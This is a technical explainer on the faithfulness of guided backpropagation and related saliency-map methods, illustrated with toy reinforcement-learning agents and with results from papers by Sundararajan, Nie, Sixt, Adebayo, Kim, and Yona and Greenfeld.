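Subtracting the gradient maps of the two actions gives the gradient map of the gap between their Q-values, (−2, 4, 0). Subtracting the guided maps gives zero for every pixel, although the guided map of the gap is also (−2, 4, 0). Guided backpropagation therefore lacks the property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call linearity, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs to equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Comparing two actions with guided backpropagation thus requires subtracting the Q-values first, then running a single backward pass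 from the gap.

The order of subtraction also matters. For Q_right − Q_left, the only active unit with a non-zero gradient is h₂, and its gradient is −2, so the guided map is blank. The gradient map only changes sign. Guided backpropagation therefore gives a useful map when we ask why the agent preferred left and an empty one when we ask what held right back, even though these are the same question here. Computing the guided map for both orders covers more of the evidence, but it can still miss paths like the one through A and B.

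A duelling network makes a similar comparison when it subtracts the mean advantage. Each unit in the last hidden layer of the advantage stream then receives a gradient equal to its weight for the chosen action minus its average weight across all actions. Guided backpropagation therefore keeps an active unit whose weight for the chosen action is above its average, even if that weight is negative. If the small agent measured each action against the mean of its two Q-values, left would have an advantage of h₂ and right an advantage of −h₂. The guided map for left would be (−1, 2, 0) and the map for right would be blank. Subtracting the mean restores features that favour an action relative to the others, but the map still omits those that count against it.

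The backward pass should start after the mean has been subtracted. If a feature of the frame raises every raw advantage by the same amount, subtracting the mean cancels the increase and no Q-value changes, but the feature can still appear in a map of one raw advantage. With ordinary gradients, subtracting the mean map afterwards gives the same result. With guided backpropagation it doesn't, because clipping has already removed negative gradients during the computation of each map.

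The guided maps of the value and advantage streams also do not add up to the guided map of the Q-value. The two streams share the convolutional layers, where their backward signals are added. Suppose an active unit in the last convolutional layer receives +3 from the value stream and −1 from the advantage stream. It passes on 2 in the map of the Q-value, but 3 and 0 in the separate maps, because clipping removes the −1. The separate maps that Wang and colleagues made for Enduro did not have this problem because they used ordinary derivatives, which do add up before absolute values are taken.

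### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues worked from axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished the faults of an explanation method from those of the network or from the effects of altering the image. One of their axioms, Sensitivity(a), applies to an input and a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. If the two differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, the axiom requires that feature to receive a non-zero score.

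Their counterexample for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet is a network with two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the input to the outer ReLU is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. Lowering x₂ to 0 raises the output to 2, and raising x₂ to 2 lowers the output to 0. If the baseline is (3, 0), it differs from (3, 1) only in x₂ and gives a different output, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂.

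The backward pass starts with 1 at the output. The outer ReLU is active and the gradient is positive, so all three rules pass it on. The connection to the ReLU for x₂ has a weight of −1, so a gradient of −1 arrives there. This ReLU is active too, so the gradient map gives x₂ its correct derivative of −1. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet block the negative signal and give x₂ a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this happens for every input, because the signal reaching this ReLU is never positive.

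Elsewhere, the paper attributes the failure of both methods to ReLUs that are switched off at the input. This cannot explain the counterexample, where the clipping alone causes the failure. Every ReLU in it is active at (3, 1), and the deconvnet's rule does not depend on whether a ReLU is active.

Another of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs to receive equal scores. Ordinary gradients satisfy it, but guided backpropagation can violate it. Suppose the three-pixel agent's Q_left contains 2·max(0, 2 − x₃) − 4 in place of −2h₃. For any brightness between 0 and 1, both expressions equal −2x₃, so Q_left stays the same on every possible frame. But the new unit is active and has a positive gradient of 2, which passes the ReLU and is then multiplied by a weight of −1, so the guided score of the enemy pixel changes from 0 to −2. Whether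 a threat appears in a guided map may therefore depend on whether training produced a unit that detects the enemy and lowers the Q-value, or one that detects its absence and raises the Q-value.

### Saturation

Ordinary gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Once a feature has had its full effect, its derivative is zero, as with the fully bright pixel in the first section. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat.

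The same function also separates saturation from the effect of the clipping:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Why the guided score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | The ReLU is active, but its incoming gradient is −1. |
| x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The ReLU is inactive, and its incoming gradient is −1. |

When *x* is 0.5, brightening it raises the output by switching off a unit that lowers the output. Guided backpropagation still gives *x* no score, so the clipping has removed evidence for the output as well as evidence against it. When *x* is 2, the gradient also fails to give it a score.

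Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, in which the output is 1 when either or both inputs are 1. An agent that flees whenever at least one of two enemies is close might contain something similar. When both enemies are close, the gradient map and the guided map are blank. A perturbation map that hides one enemy at a time is also blank, because the remaining enemy keeps the output at 1.

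Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplying the average by the distance between them. From 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Averaging guided gradients along the same path would give 0, because the clipping blocks the signal wherever the ReLU is active.

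The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, and an agent may have no obvious one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. But Huber and colleagues found that some of their Atari agents gave strongly negative Q-values and advantages to fully masked frames, so a black screen may not be neutral.

### From exciting a unit to making a decision

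Springenberg and colleagues deliberately left out inhibition because they wanted to see what excites a unit. But the map can also omit a pattern that excites the unit indirectly, by suppressing something that inhibits it.

Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, defend this omission for explaining a network's decisions. They trained a classifier to tell whether a photograph is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and made guided maps of the output with the highest score. A pixel can raise that output by exciting features that support it or by suppressing some other feature. They argue that in the second case the pixel is evidence that a feature is absent. Any photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so a map of the absent ones would explain little.

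This is a reasonable argument for leaving out indirect support, but guided backpropagation also removes features that are present and lower the output, such as the enemy in the three-pixel agent. The enemy's unit, h₃, is active, and the enemy is among the few things in the frame, so the large number of absent features is no reason to ignore it. Absence can also matter in a game, such as when a gap in the bricks makes a shot worthwhile.

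The agent also chooses by comparing Q-values, so evidence against one action can decide the choice as well as evidence for another. The three-pixel agent moves left entirely because of h₂, a unit that lowers both Q-values but lowers Q_left less. The guided map of Q_left omits h₂ and shows only h₁, which supports both actions equally.

Joshi and Guerzhoy's own example has a similar weakness. Their classifier labelled an upside-down photograph as upright, and the guided map outlined a wine glass. They suggest that the network mistook the glass for a light fixture, which usually hangs from the ceiling. The glass may well have raised the "upright" output, but it could have raised the "180 degrees" output just as much, in which case it would not explain the error. They call such readings "necessarily speculative", but claim in their conclusion to have shown that the network relies on detecting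 objects. A guided map of the difference between the two outputs would address the mistake more directly, and removing the glass from the photograph would test the explanation.

An agent's guided map also depends on whether engineers train it to maximise reward or to minimise cost. Both can produce the same behaviour, and a network that estimates cost may compute exactly −Q. This only flips the sign of the gradient map, so its absolute values stay the same. The guided map of Q_left, however, changes from (1, 1, 0) to (−1, 2, 2), so the enemy now appears in it even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

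## Why guided backpropagation maps resemble the input image

Guided maps are sharp and barely change from one output to another. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel attribute both properties to guided backpropagation redrawing the input image. They prove that it does this approximately in a simple network with random weights, whichever output it starts from, and argue that in a trained network it redraws part of the image. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a recognisable map from one can't be evidence of learning.

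### The proof for a random network

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. It has *N* filters with *p* weights each. As the filters slide across the image *x*, they meet *J* overlapping patches. Write $w_i$ for the weights of filter *i*, $y_j$ for the pixels of patch *j*, and $V_{ij}$ for the weight that connects filter *i* at patch *j* to the chosen logit:

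$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_{ij}\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot y_j)$$

All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, and there are no bias terms.

The gradient that arrives at each ReLU is simply $V_{ij}$. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if $V_{ij}$ is positive and the filter fired, meaning that $w_i\cdot y_j>0$. It then multiplies the surviving number by the filter's weights and adds the result to the map at the position of the patch. If $D_j^{\top}$ stands for the operation of putting *p* numbers back at position *j*, the map is

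$$\text{guided map}=\sum_{j}D_j^{\top}\sum_{i}\max(0,V_{ij})\,[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

With many filters, the inner sum is close to $N$ times the average of a single term. Because $V_{ij}$ and $w_i$ are independent, that average is the product of an average over $V_{ij}$ and an average over $w_i$.

The output weights average zero before clipping. Clipping sets the negative weights to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the average rises to $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40c$.

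Next come the filters. A filter fires if it points, even slightly, in the same direction as the patch. Among the filters that fired, the components at right angles to the patch are as often negative as positive and cancel out. The components along the patch are all positive and do not cancel. The average is therefore a small copy of the patch:

$$\text{average of }[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,w_i=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

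A patch of two pixels and four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are enough to show this effect. If the patch is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, the first two filters fire and add up to (2, 0). If the patch is (0, 1), the first and third fire and add up to (0, 2). If both pixels are white, only (1, 1) fires. In each case the sum of the filters that fired has the same pattern as the patch, although nobody designed the filters to detect it.

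Finally, the copies go back to the places they came from. Each pixel lies in several overlapping patches and receives a contribution from each. If all patches have the same overall brightness $\|y_j\|$, and we ignore the edges of the image, every pixel ends up with its own original value times one constant:

$$\text{guided map}\approx\frac{Nc^2}{2\pi}\sum_jD_j^{\top}\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}\approx\text{constant}\times x$$

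The weights of the chosen logit affect this result only through their average after clipping. This average is the same for every logit, so all outputs give approximately the same map.

Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in this proof but don't describe it. A remaining difference between the main text and the appendix suggests what it was. The main text still treats the clipped weights as half-normal, which is the distribution of the positive draws alone and has a mean of about 0.80*c*. The full proof in the appendix uses a rectified distribution that also counts the zeros, which halves the mean to 0.40*c*. The filters that didn't fire need the same correction, so the constant in front of *x* falls to a quarter of its former value. The theorem still holds because rescaling the maps for viewing removes the constant.

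The assumption of equal brightness matters more for a game than for a photograph. The proof recovers only the direction of each patch, so dim and bright patches have equal weight. In a single frame, each pixel in a patch of 64 equally bright pixels gets a score proportional to 1/8, while each bright pixel in a patch with four equally bright pixels on black gets a score proportional to 1/2. Small isolated objects such as a ball should therefore appear brighter in the map than large ones, even if the network has never been trained.

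### Why the true gradient gives noise

The gradient map differs from the guided map only in keeping the negative output weights. With these included, the output weights average zero, so the copies of the patch cancel. In the example with the patch (1, 0), suppose the two filters that fired have output weights of 1 and −1. The gradient map is then (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which gives the black pixel a score of 2 and the white pixel a score of 0. Nie and colleagues prove that with many filters, the gradient map approaches normally distributed noise.

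The noise is faithful here, because the output of a random network does depend haphazardly on its input pixels. Guided backpropagation produces a clear picture from the same network by discarding half the terms.

The deconvnet also gives noise here, for a different reason. It clips the output weights without accounting for which filters fired, and the average over all filters is zero. With max-pooling, the largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from a filter that fired. The recorded positions of the maxima therefore restore most of the missing information about which filters fired, and the deconvnet begins to reconstruct the image too. This offers another explanation for Springenberg and colleagues' observation that the deconvnet worked much better with pooling than without it.

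Experiments agreed with these predictions. Nie and colleagues ran the three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a random network with 256 filters of 7×7×3 weights and a stride of 2. Only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image. When they added max-pooling, the deconvnet did too, while the gradient map remained noise. A random VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier, gave the same results, and its guided map reproduced the photograph's fine detail. The proof extends to deep networks because, with wide layers of random weights, the signal that reaches the first layer's ReLUs is still made up of roughly independent, zero-mean numbers. Clipping them has the same effect as clipping $V_{ij}$.

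### How many filters are enough

The proof relies on averages, so it needs enough filters for the average to settle. Nie and colleagues estimate that to keep the error below ε, it is enough to have a number of filters of the order

$$N\sim\frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from factors that the estimate leaves out. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has *p* = 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, which they round to an order of 10³.

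Small filters therefore make recovery easier. In a fully connected network, each unit sees the whole image, so *p* is the total number of pixels. Nie and colleagues tried one with 4,096 hidden units and got only noise from guided backpropagation. On a photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, even a network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The first layer of the 2015 DQN has filters of 8×8 pixels across four frames, so *p* = 256. For an error of 0.1, the same formula gives 25,600 filters, but the network has only 32. With 32 filters, the error is √(256/32) ≈ 2.8. The guarantee is not useful for this network because that error is much larger than the quantity to be estimated, which has a length of only 0.4 when the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

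The network's input may still be recoverable, because the estimate is an upper bound on the number of filters needed. Guided backpropagation produced recognisable pictures with 64 filters of 7×7×3 weights, although the formula gives 14,700 for filters of that size.

The assumptions of the proof also allow a more direct calculation of how clearly an object stands out from the noise. Suppose a patch contains *n* equally bright numbers and is otherwise black, and let *m* be the number of patches that cover each pixel. At a bright pixel, each patch contributes $Nc^2/(2\pi\sqrt{n})$ on average, with random fluctuations of about $\sqrt{N}c^2/2$. The contributions add up in proportion to *m*, while the fluctuations grow only with √*m*, so the ratio of picture to noise is

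$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{mN}{n}}$$

| Network and patch | *N* | *m* | *n* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' network with 64 filters, evenly bright patch | 64 | about 12 | 147 | 0.7 |
| DQN, patch evenly bright in all four frames | 32 | 4 | 256 | 0.2 |
| DQN, patch with eight bright numbers, such as a tiny ball in four frames | 32 | 4 | 8 | 1.3 |

Guided backpropagation through a DQN with random weights should reproduce large bright surfaces poorly, because the network has few filters and a long stride. A tiny ball on a black background should show up about as clearly as the photograph, or more clearly. If the network has no bias terms, black patches add no noise, because no filter fires on them. These numbers are rough and apply only to random weights, but they suggest that input recovery would most easily highlight the objects people most want to see in a map of an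 Atari agent.

### Trained networks

Trained weights are neither random nor independent, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. For the trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues give a less formal explanation in two parts.

The convolutional layers filter out parts of the image. After training, many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain background may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, much like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps with the output of a very simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The two looked very similar, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

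The dense layers, which come after the convolutions, do little to change this copy. Nie and colleagues found that different units in the first dense layer have nearly identical weight histograms, and they infer that each unit sends back almost the same picture. Clipping ensures that these pictures are added with positive weights, so the sum looks like any one of them, and the choice of class affects only the sum's overall strength.

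Matching weight histograms are weak evidence that two units send back the same picture, because the units can have the same set of weights attached to different inputs, and their pictures may then differ. The argument also depends on a measurement of one image classifier. In a DQN, the fully connected layer has to take account of positions, so its units may well send back different pictures.

An experiment with partly trained networks provides better evidence. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided map. Once the weights were loaded up to the first layer of the last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, although all the dense layers were still random. They also randomized a single layer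 in an otherwise trained network. The map was blurry with a random first layer, sharp but full of background with a random layer in the third block, and sharp and free of background with one in the fifth block.

In this experiment, the guided maps depend on what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, but very little on how the dense layers use those detections to decide between classes. This supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. If the same holds for an agent, a guided map in which an enemy is visible would be some evidence that the convolutional filters respond to the enemy. It would not show whether the agent flees from the enemy, shoots at it or ignores it.

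Two more experiments tested directly whether the maps depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided maps, both in the trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. The small distance for guided maps suggests that they depend little on the class. The large distance for gradient maps is weaker evidence that they do depend on it, because any two noisy pictures are far apart, whether or not the differences mean anything.

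They also altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably and the guided map hardly at all, as one would expect if guided backpropagation redraws the image. This test used one photograph, and later comparisons were less clear. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) altered ImageNet photographs with three attacks, and each existing saliency method they compared gave visually the same map before and after. An unchanged map under such an attack is therefore a weak reason to single out guided backpropagation.

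### How later layers lose their influence

Leon Sixt, with Granz and Landgraf, later studied methods that alter the backward pass. *When Explanations Lie* covers eight of them, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, and explains mathematically why later layers lose their influence under some of these methods.

The proof concerns rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides up the output's score among the units of each earlier layer. Under such a rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by one such matrix after another pushes all signals towards the same direction. Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that two classes start with the entirely different signals (1, 0) and (0, 1):

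| Layers passed | Signal from class A | Signal from class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After enough layers, the class can change only the strength of the signal, not its direction. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under mild conditions. Signals for different classes then have a cosine similarity close to 1, the value for identical directions. Rescaling the map for display removes the remaining difference in strength.

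The proof doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, because the method keeps negative weights and clips the signal instead, so its backward step isn't multiplication by a non-negative matrix. Sixt and colleagues write that the clipping causes a different failure and cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

One can nevertheless calculate how clipping makes signals alike when the weights are random. Two unrelated signals with a mean of zero have a cosine similarity of about 0. After clipping, neither has negative entries, and the similarity rises to 1/π, or 0.32. Multiplying both by the same random weights leaves the similarity unchanged on average, and the next clipping raises it again. If it was ρ before a ReLU layer, afterwards it is

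$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

The similarity is 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after each successive ReLU layer of a four-ReLU DQN, and reaches 0.92 after the 15 ReLU layers of VGG-16. With ordinary gradients, it stays near 0 at any depth because nothing is clipped. By this calculation, the guided maps of two actions in an untrained DQN would be quite similar, but less so than the maps of two classes in VGG-16. Results from deep image classifiers may therefore overstate how alike a shallow agent's guided maps are. Training could raise or lower these similarities.

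Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks, using 200 validation images for each. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with random numbers, sent two such signals back towards the pixels, and compared the results. With guided backpropagation, the two unrelated signals became nearly indistinguishable in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another deep classifier, reaching a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

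Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, the converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, divided the methods into the same two groups. During this test, they also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided maps identical even when early layers were random.

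DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, was the only modified method that did not converge. It compares the input with a reference input and tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but lets them affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. Because they changed only one part of the method, this is good evidence that the missing negative signals cause the insensitivity.

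Many users overlooked this problem, in part because the standard image collections usually have one kind of object per picture. As Sixt and colleagues point out, this means there is rarely a second class whose map one would expect to look different. It is also easy to blame a strange map on the network, since no one knows what the correct map would be. Agents provide a more natural test because an agent can choose among several actions in every frame, and users can compare the maps for those actions.

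This criticism is now standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks because its backward rule differs from the true gradient.

### Information that remains in the maps

Gu and Tresp disagree that guided maps hold no information about the class. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and made a guided map for each kind present in a photograph. When they only recorded which pixels had a score above zero, the maps for two classes agreed almost perfectly. But the sizes of the scores differed. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average scores of the two maps before rescaling. Gu and Tresp calculated

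$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

and found values from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, one map is on average five times as strong as the other. They note that researchers usually rescale each map before displaying it, which hides the difference.

An average cannot show where in the image two maps differ. The maps (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) score 0.5 on this measure, yet they highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. A difference in strength indicates that the network's units support one class more than another, but we can already learn something similar from the logits. People use a saliency map to find out which part of the image is responsible for the network's output.

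Gu and Tresp's second step is more relevant to that question. They divide each colour channel of every map by its total, subtract the map of a competing class, and keep the positive remainder. Nothing would remain if the two maps differed only in strength, but in their examples something did. For a photograph of a vulture that the network classified correctly, the remainder lay on the head. When an attack caused the network to mistake the bird for a kite, the remainder lay on the wings. They then perturbed the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest in attacked images, and the network recovered more of its accuracy with their method than with the others. So the relative values within guided maps carry some information about the class, at least in VGG-16.

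The amount may be small. Sixt and colleagues considered a similar subtraction for LRP maps and concluded that it does not solve the convergence problem, because it only enlarges whatever difference survived the backward pass. Subtraction cannot recover information that clipping has removed. For the three-pixel agent, whose guided maps for left and right are identical, Gu and Tresp's subtraction gives a blank map.

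*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps of guided backpropagation and similar methods represent the input information that the network uses for its decision, not scores of how much each pixel matters. The paper also objects that earlier theories describe the odd behaviour of these maps without predicting anything new. Its interpretation fits the way trained convolutional layers remove background from the map, but fits less well with the finding that random dense layers leave the map almost unchanged. A network with random dense layers makes different decisions, presumably from different information, so the map seems to show what the convolutional layers pass on, whether or not the decision uses it.

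### RectGrad

Others have tried to repair the rule. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim and colleagues propose Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, which raises the bar that a signal has to clear at each ReLU. Let *a* be a unit's activation and *R* the gradient that arrives at it. RectGrad passes on

$$R\cdot[\,a\cdot R>\tau\,]$$

and multiplies the final result by the input. With τ = 0, the condition is the same as in guided backpropagation. Kim and colleagues instead set τ separately for each layer, usually so high that only the top 2% of units pass.

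Kim and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed as the share of units blocked by the threshold τ rose from 20% to 80%. They suspect that most of the products *a*·*R* are zero, so τ stays near zero over this range and the method still acts like guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Above 80%, the maps became sparser. On a photograph of a butterfly, a threshold above 95% left mainly the spots on its wings.

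Kim and colleagues argue that the proof by Nie and colleagues does not apply to RectGrad, because the product *a*·*R* doesn't follow a normal distribution and τ varies from layer to layer. But RectGrad could still recover the input even though the proof does not cover it.

Their experiments are better evidence. They pasted the same patch of random noise into the corner of every training image in CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier on the modified images. The patch doesn't help tell the classes apart, so a good map should leave it blank. RectGrad and DeepLIFT came close to doing so, while guided backpropagation and the other methods attributed a noticeable share of the score to the patch. This is consistent with guided backpropagation redrawing whatever is in the picture, but ordinary gradient maps had the same fault.

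Kim and colleagues also removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained new classifiers on the damaged images, and measured how much accuracy remained. If the removed pixels were important, accuracy should be low. In a second test they removed the lowest-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy was lost. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Ranking of pixels | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
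|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Guided backpropagation did slightly better than a random ranking, and the gradient map did slightly worse. RectGrad was clearly ahead when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. However, this test trains new classifiers after removing the pixels, so its results indicate which pixels help identify the object in general. A method can therefore do well by finding the object without explaining how the original network reached its decision.

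Sixt and colleagues later added RectGrad to their comparison, using the recommended threshold, which lets 2% through. Its signals converged like those of guided backpropagation, and its maps stayed nearly the same when the later layers had random weights. Kim and colleagues had reported that RectGrad maps changed when a slightly altered photograph fooled the network, and took this as a sign that the maps depend on the class. But such an alteration also changes which early units are active, and that can change a map even if the later layers have no effect on it. RectGrad appears to pick out the object more cleanly than guided backpropagation, but to be just as insensitive to the layers that turn detected features into a decision.

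## Testing whether the maps depend on what the network learned

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, the map should change when the network is replaced by one that has learned nothing or has learned something different. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this principle to design two tests, and concluded that the gradient map and Grad-CAM pass while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Later researchers disputed the study's choice of images and how it measured change in the maps.

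### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues made a map with a trained network, replaced learned weights with random numbers, and made a second map of the same image. They did this in two ways. Cascading randomisation randomises the layers one after another, from the output layer back to the input, until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation randomises a single layer and keeps the others as trained, which helps to identify the layers a map depends on.

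In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can only do this by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give a medical example. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map did not explain the link between the scan and the correct diagnosis.

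| Network | Training images | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, randomised in 17 steps | ImageNet photographs | random weights |
| Small convolutional network with 32 and 64 filters of 5×5 and a layer of 1,024 units | handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion MNIST) | both |
| Fully connected network with 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units | the same two collections | both |

The small convolutional network is the closest of these to an Atari agent's DQN.

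Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the maps rank the pixels, once by signed score and once by absolute value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps window by window. The fourth summarises the edge directions in each part of a map and correlates the summaries. To see what a low value looks like, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

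For gradient maps of Inception v3, the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues report that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any network, however many layers they randomised, and barely changed when they randomised one layer at a time. They also made guided maps of an X-ray of a child's hand with two copies of Inception v4, one trained to estimate bone age and one completely random, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

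Later work supports only part of this result. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the bug, which had kept the guided maps from changing when early layers were randomized and may also have affected the X-ray comparison. Experiments by Nie and colleagues showed that the maps depend on learned weights near the input and hardly at all on those near the output.

Adebayo and colleagues saw Grad-CAM's maps change, but by SSIM the maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation did. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which leaves little fine structure to differ. The similarity would also help explain why Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Its map is the product of the other two, so it would have changed if one of them had changed a lot and the other had not.

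When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, the gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps also changed visibly but remained plausible. For an image of a zero, the guided map still had positive scores across most of the digit.

This problem differs from insensitivity because the map did respond to the change in training. A viewer who saw only the second map would have no reason to suspect that the network had memorised wrong labels. But the digit is the only thing in the picture, and a network has to use it even to memorise a wrong label. A map that covers the digit may therefore be correct for both networks.

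### Comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or any training. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. The researchers also erased everything except the edges from an image and made new maps. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full image, which the researchers take as a sign that these methods mostly use edges.

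To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that sums all the units. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an evenly coloured area, the surrounding units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, which changes the gradient. Even an untrained network therefore produces a map in which edges stand out.

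In the network used for this analysis, the gradient that arrives at every ReLU is exactly 1, so guided backpropagation has nothing negative to clip and produces the same map as the plain gradient. The analysis therefore does not explain why guided backpropagation failed the test and the gradient map passed. The proof by Nie and colleagues comes closer to an explanation because it covers output weights of both signs, the case in which the two methods differ.

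A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is also weak evidence that the map is unfaithful. Many filters in a trained network respond to edges, so a faithful map would often show edges too. Training the convolutional layers removes background from a guided map, whereas an edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network.

### Images in which one object decides the label

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail the test because of the images used. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a random network may respond to it, and the correct map for a trained network also covers it. The two maps then agree, but this is not evidence that the saliency method is flawed. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have a single object in the centre.

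Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task on which a network was trained affects both its weights and the choice of test images. They propose to measure the effect of training on the map of an image *x* by averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task *t*, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones for which the correct map should differ from that of a random network:

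| Images | What decides the label | Guided map of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | whether the bottom half is missing | clearly different from the random network's |
| Digits with an added rectangle, an added empty circle or nothing | the digit for one network, the added shape for another | highlights the object that decides the label |
| Two small photographs combined, one from each of two groups of classes | the photograph from the first group | highlights that photograph |

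One image of the third kind pairs a photograph of an espresso, which decides the label, with one of a baboon, which is irrelevant. The guided map of a network fine-tuned on such pairs had positive scores only on the espresso. The guided maps of the same network before fine-tuning and of a random network had positive scores on both photographs. Gradient maps also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer gradient maps to guided maps.

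The digits with added shapes provide the best evidence that guided maps contain some information about what a network has learned to use. The two networks were trained on the same kind of image, but their guided maps highlighted different objects, which no edge detector could do.

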